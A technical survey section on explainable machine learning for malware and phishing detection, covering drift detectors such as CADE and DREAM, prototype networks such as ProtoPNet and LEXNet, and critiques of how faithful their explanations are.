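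## Explaining and correcting errors on new malware families

Some classifiers predict a program's malware family, not just whether it is malicious. They can output only the families in their training data, so they assign samples from a new family to old ones, often with high confidence. New families are one form of concept drift. The other is gradual change within known families and in harmless software. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which the F1 of an Android malware classifier trained on one year of data fell from 0.99 to 0.76 over six months.

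The usual remedy starts with a second model, the drift detector, which picks out samples unlike the training data. An analyst examines some of them and names their families, and engineers then retrain the classifier with the new labels. The labelling budget, which is the number of samples the analyst can label, is small. In *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection*, Li, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) describe expanding a training set as slow, costly and sometimes impractical because analysts can label only so many samples a day.

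An explanation could help the analyst see what is new about a flagged sample. It could also let the analyst correct more than the family name, so that the classifier learns more from each labelled sample. CADE, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, is designed to do the first, and DREAM is designed to do both.

### Distance from typical cases

CADE stands for Contrastive Autoencoder for Drifting Detection and Explanation. Its autoencoder compresses an input $x$ into a shorter list of numbers $z$ and rebuilds the input from it as $\hat{x}$. CADE trains it with two losses. The first penalises the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, so that $z$ keeps most of the information about the program. The second, the contrastive loss, compares pairs of programs whose compressed forms lie a distance $d_{ij}$ apart:

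$$\ell_{ij}=\begin{cases}d_{ij}^2 & \text{if both belong to the same family}\\ \max(0,\,m-d_{ij})^2 & \text{if they belong to different families}\end{cases}$$

With a margin $m$ of 10, two samples from the same family at a distance of 2 add 4 to the loss. Two samples from different families add 9 at a distance of 7 and nothing at distances above 10. Training therefore gathers each family into a cluster and pushes the clusters apart.

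CADE then averages the compressed forms of each family's samples to get a centroid. The centroids serve as prototypes, although each is an average rather than an actual program. The drift score of a new sample is its distance to the nearest centroid.

Suppose the training data contain two families, FakeInstaller with its centroid at (0, 0) and an adware family with its centroid at (10, 0). Nearly all training samples lie within 3 of their family's centroid. A sample from a new family that locks the phone and demands money lands at (4, 7). It is 8.1 from the FakeInstaller centroid and 9.2 from the adware centroid, both well over 3, so CADE flags it.

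To explain the flag, CADE takes a real training sample $x_r$ close to the nearest centroid and copies some of its features into the new sample $x_d$. A mask $m$ (a list of numbers, unrelated to the margin above) marks which features to copy:

$$x'_d = x_d\odot(1-m)+x_r\odot m$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of the lists. CADE searches for a small set of features whose replacement brings the sample as close as possible to the centroid. In the constructed example, removing the requests for administrator rights and for drawing over other apps might move the sample to (1, 2), which is 2.2 from FakeInstaller's centroid. Replacing the address of an advertising server moves it to (4, 6.5), which is 7.6 away, so the explanation would list the two requests.

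This is feature attribution with a prototype as the point of comparison. It shows the analyst how the sample differs from FakeInstaller, but the analyst still has to work out that an app with these two permissions may be ransomware.

### Behaviours inside the drift detector

CADE trains its autoencoder without using the classifier, so it may flag samples that the classifier handles well and miss some that it gets wrong. The DREAM paper tested this on 4,410 malicious Android apps from 180 families and 43,641 harmless apps, using a deep network that separates the two. It measured how well each drift score picked out the samples that the network misclassified, using AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. CADE averaged 0.645 over the years 2016 to 2020, about the same as a score based only on the classifier's own confidence (0.647), and fell from 0.721 in the first year to 0.487 in the last.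 DREAM averaged 0.791. CADE was at a disadvantage in this test because it was built to find new families.

Yiling He and four colleagues presented DREAM at the ACM CCS conference in 2025, after posting a first version in 2024. DREAM keeps CADE's contrastive autoencoder but gives some of the numbers in $z$ a meaning. These explicit units each stand for one malicious behaviour. Kong, Zhao and Jackson, in *DREAM*, a slide presentation of the published paper, list the ten behaviours:

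- theft of private data
- abuse of text messages and calls
- remote control
- theft from bank accounts
- ransom
- abuse of accessibility functions
- privilege escalation, which means gaining rights the app should not have
- stealthy downloads
- aggressive advertising
- abuse of premium-rate services

The other numbers in $z$ are unnamed implicit units. DREAM needs them because families often share behaviours, so ten scores may not be enough to tell the families apart.

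The concept presence loss trains the explicit units. For behaviour $i$, let $l_i$ be the label (1 if present, 0 if absent) and $p_i$ the probability that DREAM computes from the unit:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}=-\sum_i m_i\big[l_i\log p_i+(1-l_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

The entry $m_i$ is 0 if nobody knows whether the behaviour is present, so the label has no effect on training. This is a sensible way to handle gaps in threat reports and sandbox runs.

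The concept reliability loss connects the autoencoder to the classifier $M$. It compares the classifier's probabilities for the original program with those for the rebuilt one, over all families $k$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rel}}=-\sum_k M(x)_k\,\log M(\hat{x})_k$$

If the autoencoder discards information the classifier uses, the two sets of probabilities differ and the loss rises. The full training objective is a weighted sum of these two losses and the two losses from CADE.

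DREAM's drift score also uses the reliability loss. It adds this loss to the negative logarithm of the classifier's top probability, which is small when the classifier is confident. Suppose a classifier with two families gives a FakeInstaller sample and the new ransomware sample the same probabilities, 0.95 and 0.05, so its confidence alone can't separate them. After the autoencoder rebuilds both samples, the probabilities are 0.94 and 0.06 for the FakeInstaller sample but 0.50 and 0.50 for the ransomware, because the autoencoder never learned to rebuild such a program. If the two terms have equal weights, the drift score is 0.25 for the FakeInstaller sample and 0.74 for the ransomware.

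Computing the score doesn't require stored training data, which helps if a company cannot keep or share its samples. But if the classifier confidently assigns the wrong family to both the original and the rebuilt program, the score stays low even if the sample is far from every centroid.

DREAM explains a flag much as CADE does, but its mask covers the units in $z$ instead of the input features. It replaces some units of the flagged sample with those of a typical sample of the predicted family, rebuilds a program description from the result and runs the classifier on it. It searches for replacements that bring the sample close to the family's centroid and make the classifier confident and consistent. For the ransomware, the explanation might be that "ransom" sets it apart from FakeInstaller, which an analyst can check directly.

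However, the mask also covers the implicit units. If one of these unnamed units accounts for most of the difference, the analyst is no better off than with the numbered units of the firmware network by Georgiades and colleagues.

### From an analyst's correction to the classifier

Retraining on a few new samples often works badly. *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection* attributes this to features that helped with the old malware but are missing from the new. It proposes training a network on features that stay the same before and after the drift. With DREAM, the analyst instead provides more information about each sample.

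The DREAM team gives the example of GhostCtrl, an Android family. The analyst confirms the family name and states that the sample steals private data, abuses text messages and calls, controls the phone remotely and demands a ransom. By implication, the remaining behaviours are absent. DREAM then updates the classifier, with parameters $\Theta$, and the drift detector, with parameters $\Psi$, together:

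$$\min_{\Theta,\Psi}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}(\Theta)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}}(\Psi)+\lambda_3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rel}}(\Theta,\Psi)$$

DREAM uses the family name in the classification loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}$ and the behaviours in the presence loss, which is part of the detector's loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}}$. Once the detector's loss falls below a threshold, DREAM updates the detector more slowly to avoid overfitting to the few new samples.

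Only the last term connects the autoencoder and the classifier. Correcting a behaviour changes the autoencoder and therefore the programs it rebuilds, and the classifier has to give similar answers for the original and rebuilt versions. This is much less direct than in a concept bottleneck model, where a corrected score changes the verdict at once, but here the correction can also affect future samples.

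### How many labels the corrections save

DREAM tested the update on two Android collections, Drebin (3,317 samples from 2010 to 2012) and the more recent Malradar (2,589 samples), using eight families from each with at least 100 samples per family. Each round left one family out of training, trained a classifier on 80% of the samples from the other families, and tested it on the rest together with the missing family. The tests covered every family and three classifiers. One classifier used Drebin's yes-or-no features, one used MaMaDroid's statistics on which groups of system functions call each other, and the third, DAMD, used raw instructions.

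The table gives accuracy for the classifier with Drebin's features, after ordinary retraining on family labels and after DREAM's joint update.

| Labelled samples | Drebin data, ordinary | Drebin data, DREAM | Malradar data, ordinary | Malradar data, DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.168 | 0.778 | 0.207 | 0.525 |
| 20 | 0.497 | 0.905 | 0.336 | 0.913 |
| 30 | 0.744 | 0.952 | 0.629 | 0.948 |
| 40 | 0.849 | 0.943 | 0.657 | 0.964 |
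| 100 | 0.901 | 0.973 | 0.892 | 0.981 |

On the Drebin data, DREAM reached an accuracy of 0.9 with 20 labels, while ordinary retraining needed 100, a saving of 80% according to the preprint. That figure is too precise because the label budgets tested were far apart, and ordinary retraining could have passed 0.9 anywhere between 41 and 100 labels. For the published paper, Kong and colleagues give 19 labels for DREAM and 84 for ordinary retraining. This is a saving of about 77%, which is close to the 76.6% in the abstract and is a better figure to quote than 80%.

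DREAM did better in all 30 comparisons of classifier, dataset and budget, but the gain varied widely. With MaMaDroid's features on Malradar, DREAM raised accuracy with 100 labels from 0.811 to 0.829. That classifier never reached an accuracy of 0.9 on either dataset with any budget, so the headline saving does not apply to it.

The largest gains are the least informative because ordinary retraining performed extremely poorly with few labels. If the eight families were equally large, the known ones would make up about 58% of the test samples, so an old classifier that recognised all of them but missed the new family completely would score 0.58. Ordinary retraining with ten labels scored 0.168, probably because the team replaced the classifier's output layer with a random one to make room for the new family, and ten samples are too few to retrain it. DREAM did far better from the same random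 layer, but a stronger baseline would have kept the old output weights and added a new set for the new family.

The comparison also does not show how much of the gain comes from the behaviour labels, because DREAM's update differs from ordinary retraining in using rebuilt programs and the detector's losses as well. Running the joint update without behaviour labels would isolate their effect.

These experiments used dataset labels in place of feedback from an analyst. Malradar lists each family's behaviours according to threat reports, and DREAM adds the same kind of list to Drebin. Nobody measured how long a real analyst would take to give this feedback or how often it would be wrong. If naming a family takes 30 minutes per sample and checking ten behaviours takes another hour, 100 ordinary labels take 50 hours and 20 labels with behaviours take 30 hours. The analyst would then save 40% of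 the time, even though the number of labelled samples falls by 80%.

The team replies that an analyst can state the behaviours once for a whole family with little effort, as in the experiments. That works for a family with a published report. But the first samples of a new family may well arrive before any report, and then someone has to work out the behaviours from the code.

A smaller experiment simulated analysts' mistakes by making 0%, 2%, 6% and 10% of 50 labels wrong. Ordinary retraining's score fell from 0.863 with no errors to 0.772 with 10%, while DREAM scored 0.956, 0.916, 0.976 and 0.959. DREAM's highest score came with three wrong labels (6%), which are unlikely to have improved the classifier, so differences of a few points here are probably chance. The team suggests that revising the explanations made DREAM robust. But if only the family names were wrong, the correct behaviour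 lists would still have indicated the right family, and a real analyst who mistakes the family may well mistake its behaviours too. Random mistakes are also easier to withstand than deliberate poisoning of the training data, which the team left for later work.

### Scoring the explanations

DREAM tested the explanations by replacing the units that each method selected and computing the drift score of the altered sample. Its main measure, the Cross Boundary P-value, is the share of training samples from the predicted family whose drift score is at least as high as the altered sample's. Samples that are completely ordinary for their family would score about 0.5 on average. A second measure, the distance reduction rate, is the share of the distance to the reference sample that the replacement removed. The results are for Drebin's features and data, averaged over the eight held-out families.

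| Explanation method | Cross Boundary P-value | Distance reduction |
|---|---|---|
| DREAM | 0.391 | 0.798 |
| CADE's search, adapted to DREAM's units | 0.351 | 0.787 |
| Integrated Gradients on the drift score | 0.198 | 0.328 |
| Random choice of units | 0.144 | 0.225 |

The large gap between the two upper rows and the two lower ones shows that searching for a set of replacements works better than ranking units by gradient. The difference between DREAM and adapted CADE is much smaller. DREAM did better for every held-out family, but two of the eight families account for 71% of its total lead. For the largest family, the scores were 0.348 and 0.347.

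DREAM's small lead also comes partly from the design of the test. Its search minimises the distance to the centroid plus two terms that measure the classifier's uncertainty and inconsistency. The main measure is computed from a drift score with two parts. The uncertainty term is one of them, and the inconsistency term is a close variant of the other. CADE's search minimises only the distance. The two methods almost tie on the distance measure, which both are designed to minimise.

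The team prefers the Cross Boundary P-value because it depends on the classifier's output, which is a fair reason for an explainer to optimise it. But since DREAM optimises this measure, the result shows that its search worked and is only weak evidence that it chose the right behaviours, especially since adapted CADE used DREAM's autoencoder and therefore the same behaviour units.

DREAM can also select input features instead of units. With input features, it scored 0.331 on the main measure, compared with 0.228 for Integrated Gradients and 0.173 for the original CADE. DREAM's score varied widely between families, with a standard deviation of 0.197.

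None of these measures compares an explanation with what the app does. A method could score well after selecting "ransom" for an app that never demands money, as long as replacing that unit lowers the drift score.

### Whose reasons the behaviours are

The behaviour scores are part of DREAM's drift detector. The classifier predicts from the original features and does not use "remote control" or any other named unit, so DREAM explains the classifier indirectly, through the detector.

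The reliability loss makes the proxy match the classifier's outputs, but not necessarily the features behind them. Suppose two classifiers both identify GhostCtrl perfectly. One uses the code for remote control, and the other uses a server address that all the training samples happen to contain. If the rebuilt programs keep both features, the two classifiers give the same probabilities, so the reliability loss is the same for both. DREAM could then report "remote control" for both, and an engineer would have no warning that the second classifier will fail once the attackers change their server.

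DREAM has better evidence than a match of outputs, because its explainer intervenes by changing units and running the classifier on the result. But changing one unit can alter many features in the rebuilt description. For example, lowering the "remote control" unit may remove the server address along with the code, since the two always occurred together in training. The rebuilt description may also not match any app that could run.

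Per-family labels make this problem worse because they let the autoencoder recognise families instead of behaviours. Suppose three of the seven training families control the phone remotely. A unit that responds to exactly those three families gets a perfect presence loss, even if it is responding to something other than remote control. If ransom occurs only in the held-out family, the "ransom" unit has no positive examples until the analyst supplies some. The contrastive loss also encourages the autoencoder to recognise families, because it rewards every unit, named or not, for separating them. The leakage already described for concept bottleneck models can occur in this way.

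The most useful test would be to have DREAM predict the behaviours of a new family before anyone labels it. An analyst could check by hand whether the held-out samples control the phone remotely and compare the results with DREAM's scores. High accuracy would show that the units had learned something about behaviour that applies to unseen families. The DREAM team acknowledges that explanations may be inaccurate for samples unlike the training data, and relies on analysts to correct them. This is a reasonable way to improve the model over time, but it means that explanations are least reliable for the first analyst to open a sample of a new family, who needs them most.

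They defend the per-family labels as simple but realistic when little human effort is available, and propose that sandbox tools or language models could label samples individually in future. They would also add concepts for harmless functions to deal with change within existing classes. Both would help, though automatic labelling would introduce its own errors. The number of families is another limit. *LAMDA*, a benchmark for concept drift in Android malware, covers 1,380 families and over a million apps between 2013 and 2025. Ten behaviours can distinguish eight families fairly easily, but with more than a thousand families, many would share the same list of behaviours.

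### Checking explanations against behaviour tags

Explanations of drift on Windows malware have so far relied more on input features. Alharbi and Syed describe work by Guldemir and colleagues, who used Integrated Gradients to explain a drift score and separately compared the ATT&CK profiles of the groups of programs their detector had formed. The profiles differed more clearly for some families than for others. Because the comparison covered whole groups, an analyst could not use it to check whether the explanation of one file matched that file's behaviour.

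Alharbi and Syed propose a check for each file. Their 2026 paper is a design and a test plan, with no results yet. The system would rank incoming Windows files by how likely they are to be malicious and use feature attribution to explain each score. Two people would independently decide which features indicate which behaviours in ATT&CK or the Malware Behavior Catalog. The system would then translate the top features of a file into a set of behaviours $T^{\text{map}}$ and compare it with the behaviours $T^{\text{ref}}$ that the pattern-matching tool capa had found in the file:

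$$C=\frac{2\,|T^{\text{map}}\cap T^{\text{ref}}|}{|T^{\text{map}}|+|T^{\text{ref}}|}$$

If the explanation points to three behaviours, capa found four, and two appear in both sets, the consistency score is $4/7$, or 0.57. Files whose top features have no behavioural meaning get no score. The plan requires a count of these files because a system could otherwise look consistent by scoring only the easy ones.

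Alharbi and Syed acknowledge that the score measures plausibility. Capa's tags may be wrong, and a detector can react to something else even if the translated features match the tags perfectly. The researchers plan to test whether a high score at least goes with correct verdicts among the files ranked highest each week. They would use the Windows part of EMBER2024, with 2.34 million files from 52 weeks for training and 540,000 from the following 12 weeks for testing. A separate alarm would mark files and weeks for which the detector may no longer be reliable. EMBER2024's creators found that their detectors withstood several weeks of drift, so the 12 weeks may contain too little change to test that alarm.

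As one control, Alharbi and Syed plan to shuffle the links between features and behaviours to measure how much agreement would arise by chance. A similar control would suit DREAM. Researchers could give each family another family's behaviour list, keep the swapped lists throughout training and correction, and repeat the adaptation experiment. If 20 labels still brought the accuracy to 0.9, the saving in labels would have come from the extra training signal, not from the meaning of the behaviours.

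## Prototype networks and what a match with a prototype shows

CADE and DREAM compare a flagged sample with typical members of known families to explain how it differs from them. A prototype network also uses this kind of comparison to reach its verdict, by measuring how similar an input is to a set of prototypes and computing the class from these similarities. How much an analyst learns from a match, such as the one between the torch app and a known FakeInstaller sample, depends on what the network stores as prototypes and how it measures similarity.

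### What an expert can look at

Researchers use the word "prototype" for three different things, and an expert cannot look at all of them.

| Prototype | What it could be for the torch app | Can an expert look at it? |
|---|---|---|
| Real training case | A known FakeInstaller sample | Yes, at the whole case |
| Learned vector | A list of numbers in the middle of the FakeInstaller samples | No, only at a nearby real case or a reconstruction |
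| Learned part | A list of numbers that stands for code that texts a premium-rate number | Yes, if the network ties it to a piece of a real case |

The image classifier in *Toward Scalable and Unified Example-based Explanation and Outlier Detection* (Chong, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) selects whole training images as prototypes and computes the class from an input's similarity to them. Other systems search for similar cases after the model has made its prediction. The display can look the same, but Chong and colleagues point out that cases found this way play no part in the prediction. An analyst who reads "nearest stored case" therefore needs to know whether the model used that case or the interface looked it up afterwards.

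A learned vector is a point in the network's internal space, moved by training to a useful position. As with CADE's centroids, there may be no real case at that point. One early prototype network had a decoder to turn its vectors back into pictures, but *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that the decoder failed to produce realistic pictures for natural images. A decoder for malware would have to produce believable code, which is probably harder.

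Even when a prototype is a real case, the reader may not know which shared feature the model used to match it. *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey by Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), gives the example of two objects that are both red and round. A person may think the colour matters when the model relied on the shape. In the same way, an analyst might assume that the torch app and the FakeInstaller sample share code for sending text messages, when the network had matched an advertising library.

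Every program, even one from a new family, has a nearest case, but that case may be very different from it. An interface should therefore show the similarity as well as the case. Chong and colleagues add up the similarity scores to detect outliers, because a low total suggests that an input is unlike the training data.

### ProtoPNet step by step

Chen and colleagues developed ProtoPNet on photographs of 200 bird species and presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2019. For each species, the network learned ten prototypes, each representing a part of the bird. Many later prototype networks build on ProtoPNet.

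ProtoPNet first encodes the picture. A convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, turns 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 positions. The list of numbers at each position is called a patch, $z$. The network then computes the squared distance between every patch and every prototype $p_j$, and converts the smallest distance for each prototype into a similarity score:

$$s_j=\max_{z}\ \log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert_2^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert_2^2+\epsilon}$$

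The small number $\epsilon$ keeps the score finite when a patch coincides with the prototype. Finally, the network computes a score for each class $k$ as a weighted sum and converts the class scores into probabilities:

$$\text{score}_k=\sum_j w_{kj}\,s_j$$

Suppose a detector of this type distinguishes ransomware from backup tools, with two prototypes per class. Its encoder represents each function (a self-contained piece of code) in a program by two numbers. A new program has three functions, A at (0.9, 0.2), B at (0.2, 0.7) and C at (0.5, 0.4). The names in the table come from an analyst who looked at the prototypes' code, and $\epsilon$ is 0.0001.

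| Prototype | Class | Position | Closest function | Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Encrypts a file" | Ransomware | (0.9, 0.3) | A | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| "Deletes backup copies" | Ransomware | (0.4, 0.9) | B | 0.08 | 2.60 |
| "Adds a file to an archive" | Backup tool | (0.7, 0.4) | C | 0.04 | 3.26 |
| "Runs every night" | Backup tool | (0.1, 0.1) | C | 0.25 | 1.61 |

If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other, ransomware scores 4.61 + 2.60 = 7.21 and backup tool scores 3.26 + 1.61 = 4.87, which gives ransomware a probability of 0.91. The analyst sees function A next to the encryption code of a known sample, along with the similarity the detector used. In that sense the model is explainable by design, although the encoder that placed function A at (0.9, 0.2) is still opaque.

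The first of three training stages adjusts the encoder and prototypes together. It adds two terms to the usual classification loss. One pulls at least one patch of each training picture towards a prototype of the picture's class, and the other pushes all the picture's patches away from prototypes of other classes.

The second stage, projection, makes the prototypes visible. It replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from the training pictures of its class:

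$$p_j\leftarrow\arg\min_{z\in Z_k}\lVert z-p_j\rVert_2$$

Here $Z_k$ contains all patches from training pictures of class $k$. In the constructed example, the first stage might leave the "encrypts a file" prototype at (0.88, 0.33), where no real function lies. If the nearest function from known ransomware is at (0.9, 0.3), the prototype moves there and the analyst can read that function's code. The move also changes function A's similarity from 4.07 to 4.61. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, small moves cannot make a correct prediction wrong if its margin is wide enough.

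The third stage adjusts the weights, pushing those that connect a prototype to classes other than its own towards zero. This discourages reasoning such as "it is a backup tool because it does not look like ransomware".

For a picture of a red-bellied woodpecker, ProtoPNet matched the head to a prototypical head with a score of 6.499 and the wing to a prototypical wing with a score of 4.392. Its accuracy on cropped bird pictures was between 76.1% and 80.2%, depending on the encoder. It was more accurate than the same encoder without prototypes in two cases, and at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate in the others. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% but tripled the number of prototypes a person would have to check.

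Some prototypes resembled patches from several bird species. These usually showed background rather than part of a bird, so the method can remove them automatically. In malware, the equivalent would be library code that many unrelated programs share.

### LEXNet and Internet traffic

*A Lightweight, Efficient and Explainable-by-Design Convolutional Neural Network for Internet Traffic Classification* (Fauvel, Chen and Rossi, 2022) adapts ProtoPNet to network traffic. The resulting model, LEXNet, predicts which application produced a flow. It does not detect attacks itself, but network operators use such predictions for intrusion detection and other tasks.

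LEXNet's input is the size and direction of a flow's first 20 packets, a grid of 20 by 2 numbers. It doesn't read the packets' content, so it also works on encrypted traffic. The Huawei researchers used 9.7 million flows from 200 applications, recorded in four customer networks in China, and kept half of them for testing. A commercial tool that inspects packet content supplied the labels, so accuracy here means agreement with that tool.

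| Model | Accuracy | Microseconds per flow on an ordinary processor |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, a standard image network | 90.4% | 34.6 |
| ResNet with LEXNet's lighter building blocks | 89.7% | 20.3 |
| ProtoPNet | 86.2% | 169.7 |
| LEXNet | 89.7% | 102.7 |

Adding prototypes to the lighter ResNet therefore did not reduce its accuracy but made it five times slower. Fauvel and colleagues attribute about 80% of the extra time to the distance calculations. LEXNet still classifies about 10,000 flows per second, which they consider fast enough for network devices. It also matched ResNet's accuracy on two other traffic datasets (97.2% and 73.6%).

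LEXNet learns how many prototypes each application needs, between one and five. It ended with 340 prototypes, an average of 1.7 per application, and each covers a single position in the grid. The explanation for one application consists of a packet of size 44 in position 2 and a "descending" packet, presumably one sent towards the user, in position 8. The explanation for another consists of a packet of size 1,480 in position 8 and a descending packet in position 9.

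A network expert can compare such a signature with recorded traffic in seconds. Huawei's network experts gave input on this format, but Fauvel and colleagues did not test whether it helped anyone make a decision. The signature would help a SOC analyst only indirectly, because it suggests which application the traffic comes from. Malware that imitates the first packets of a popular service could produce the same match.

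### Phishing pages and stored logos

Reference-based phishing detectors use a kind of prototype that needs no interpretation. They store the logos of well-known brands with each brand's web domains. *Phishpedia* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes one such detector, which takes a page's screenshot and address as input. It infers from the screenshot which brand the page appears to represent, then checks whether the page's domain belongs to that brand.

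Suppose a login page shows the logo of a fictitious bank, Northbank. The detector matches it to the stored Northbank logo with a similarity of 0.94, but the page is on a domain that Northbank does not own. The detector reports phishing and marks the logo on the screenshot. The match alone would not prove phishing, because Northbank's real login page would match just as well. The verdict depends on both the match and the wrong domain. An analyst can check both without knowing how the network compares logos, and would also see if the network had confused two similar logos.

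Because the stored cases are genuine brands, the detector needs no phishing pages for training. A new attack on a stored brand, unlike a new malware family, is therefore not a new class. Lin and colleagues report that their system was more accurate and faster than six earlier approaches.

According to *KnowPhish* (2024), detectors of this type usually have high precision because almost no phishing page uses the brand's own domain. The paper's main criticism is that they miss attacks, because they may not recognise a brand if the phishing page uses a different logo from the real site or names the brand only in text. *KnowPhish* therefore adds a language model that reads the page's text and looks for known names of each brand. It still cannot recognise a brand that is missing from the store.

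False alarms have a different cause. Many harmless sites show the Facebook logo because visitors can log in with a Facebook account, and a detector that relies on logos may flag these sites as imitations of Facebook. *Inferring Phishing Intention via Webpage Appearance and Dynamics*, by Liu, Lin and colleagues, describes a system that also checks whether a page is designed to collect login details. It produced 139 false alarms, compared with 1,033 for the best alternative tested, and found a similar number of real phishing pages. An analyst could have dismissed many of the alternative's additional false alarms by looking at the matched logo, but checking each one would still have taken time.

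### When the network and a person disagree about similarity

A person can judge whether two logos look alike, but similarity between learned parts is harder to judge because the network measures it as distance in its internal space. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, were among the first to question what this distance means. They argue that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense to people only if two patches look similar to the network exactly when they look similar to a person. In their experiments on bird pictures, this condition failed in both directions.

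In the first experiment, adding noise too faint for people to see made the network match a prototype of a bird's head to another bird's stomach, with an even higher score than before. The network still classified all the altered pictures correctly, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed that the explanations had become absurd.

In the second experiment, which involved no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the pictures of 100 of the 200 species to the level of a low-quality JPEG and trained ProtoPNets on all 200 species. They then tested the networks on compressed pictures and on the uncompressed originals. The two versions looked almost the same to a person, but the similarity scores dropped sharply for the originals, and accuracy fell too. The networks had learned to use traces of compression as a sign of the species, while the explanation still showed what looked like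 a match between two birds' heads.

The same mistake can arise in many ways with security data. If most ransomware samples in a training set come from one collection and the backup tools from another, the two groups may differ in how they were compiled or stored. The match with "encrypts a file" could then depend on traces left by a compiler. Hoffmann and colleagues consider the problem minor for birds, where anyone can spot a bad match, and more serious in fields such as medical imaging. It is surely serious for machine code too.

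In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) took ProtoViT, a newer prototype network for birds, replaced its prototypes with parts of other pictures and retrained it briefly. The table gives its accuracy on birds.

| Encoder | Original prototypes | Prototypes from other bird species | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
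| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

Using car parts as prototypes lowered accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points with the best encoder. In one explanation, the bird's eye matched a car's headlight with a similarity score of 3.23 out of 4. Other matches, such as blue feathers with blue paint, seemed to depend mainly on colour.

A patch's distances to enough fixed reference points largely determine its position in the model's internal space, whatever those points represent. The last layer then only has to learn which distances go with which species. For the same reason, a ransomware detector might work well even if its prototypes came from word processors.

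The experiment shows that good accuracy is no evidence that a prototype means what it appears to mean. It does not show that ordinary prototypes are meaningless, because Baniecki and Biecek had full access to the network and chose the cars on purpose. They also warn of confirmation bias. People who expect a match tend to find a reason for it, and a small patch shows little that could contradict them.

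In a second experiment, they planted hidden triggers in a prototype network for medical images. The triggers changed about 85% of the predictions, while the displayed explanations stayed much the same. The researchers argue that concept bottleneck models would be harder to fool in these ways because a person can compare their named concepts with the input. This is plausible for deliberate manipulation, but leakage can make named concepts misleading even without an attacker.

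Better training can narrow the gap. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered pictures made ProtoPNets more robust but less accurate. PIP-Net, the network in the trigger experiment, trains on pairs of altered versions of the same picture, and its loss is lower when the two versions have similar representations. For malware, developers could similarly compile the same source code with several compilers and train the network to give the resulting binaries similar representations.

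PIP-Net's method still has limits. When Baniecki and Biecek gave bird photographs to models trained on skin lesions or bone X-rays, the models treated about 65% of them as familiar input. Another response is to explain the prototypes themselves, as *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) proposes for ProtoPNet.

### Why the highlight may be in the wrong place

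Even if the network's similarity scores match the expert's judgment, the highlighted region may not be the one that produced the score. ProtoPNet computes a similarity map on a 7 by 7 grid and stretches it to the size of the image. It then draws the smallest rectangle that contains the pixels in the top 5% of the stretched map. Every map has a top 5%, so even a poor match gets a box.

The box also rests on the assumption that a patch's numbers come only from the corresponding part of the image. Each grid position corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, but convolutions mix neighbouring positions, so after many layers a patch contains information from far outside its square. A patch at the bird's head may get its high score partly from the branch below.

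LEXNet avoids the stretching because its grid keeps the size of the input throughout. Fauvel and colleagues chose this design because stretching can make explanations less precise. But the design doesn't prevent the mixing. Each of LEXNet's nine successive convolutions lets information travel one packet further forward and backward in the flow. The numbers at position 8 can therefore depend on the size and direction of any packet from 1 to 17. An explanation that highlights the direction of packet 8 may be showing the effect of another packet's size.

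This casts doubt on how Fauvel and colleagues test faithfulness. They count LEXNet's own explanations as 100% faithful by definition and measure how often two post-hoc methods pick the same positions. Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method for image networks, did so 8.2% of the time and SHAP 5.9%. SHAP's ten highest-ranked positions, out of 40, included the prototypes' positions 27.4% of the time, compared with 25% expected from choosing ten positions at random. Fauvel and colleagues conclude from these results that post-hoc methods are unfaithful.

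That does not follow, because SHAP estimates the influence of the input, while LEXNet marks a position in a late layer. If the score at position 8 depends mostly on packet 2, SHAP correctly selects packet 2. A fairer test would change the packets outside the highlighted positions and check whether the similarity scores stay the same. SHAP may still have done badly, since it was unstable in the experiments by Warnecke and colleagues.

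Baniecki and Biecek mention work by Sacha and colleagues on such misplaced highlights in image networks, and by Xu-Darme and colleagues on the faithfulness of different ways to draw highlights. Chong and colleagues use LRP to trace each similarity score back through the network to individual pixels, with the usual uncertainties of feature attribution. Encoding each part separately is more reliable. In the constructed ransomware detector, the encoder processes functions A and B separately, so the score for A cannot come from B. But such an encoder also misses behaviour that only shows when two functions work together.

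### How many matches settle the verdict

An interface usually shows only a few of the best matches. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* that these may not be enough to determine the class. Two inputs can share the same best match and still be assigned to different classes.

Suppose the ransomware detector shows only the best match for the new program, "encrypts a file" with 4.61. The reader can infer that no other similarity exceeds 4.61, but nothing more. A backup tool that encrypts its archives might have these scores:

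| Prototype | New program | Encrypting backup tool |
|---|---|---|
| "Encrypts a file" | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| "Deletes backup copies" | 2.60 | 0.50 |
| "Adds a file to an archive" | 3.26 | 4.00 |
| "Runs every night" | 1.61 | 3.00 |
| Score for ransomware | 7.21 | 5.11 |
| Score for backup tool | 4.87 | 7.00 |

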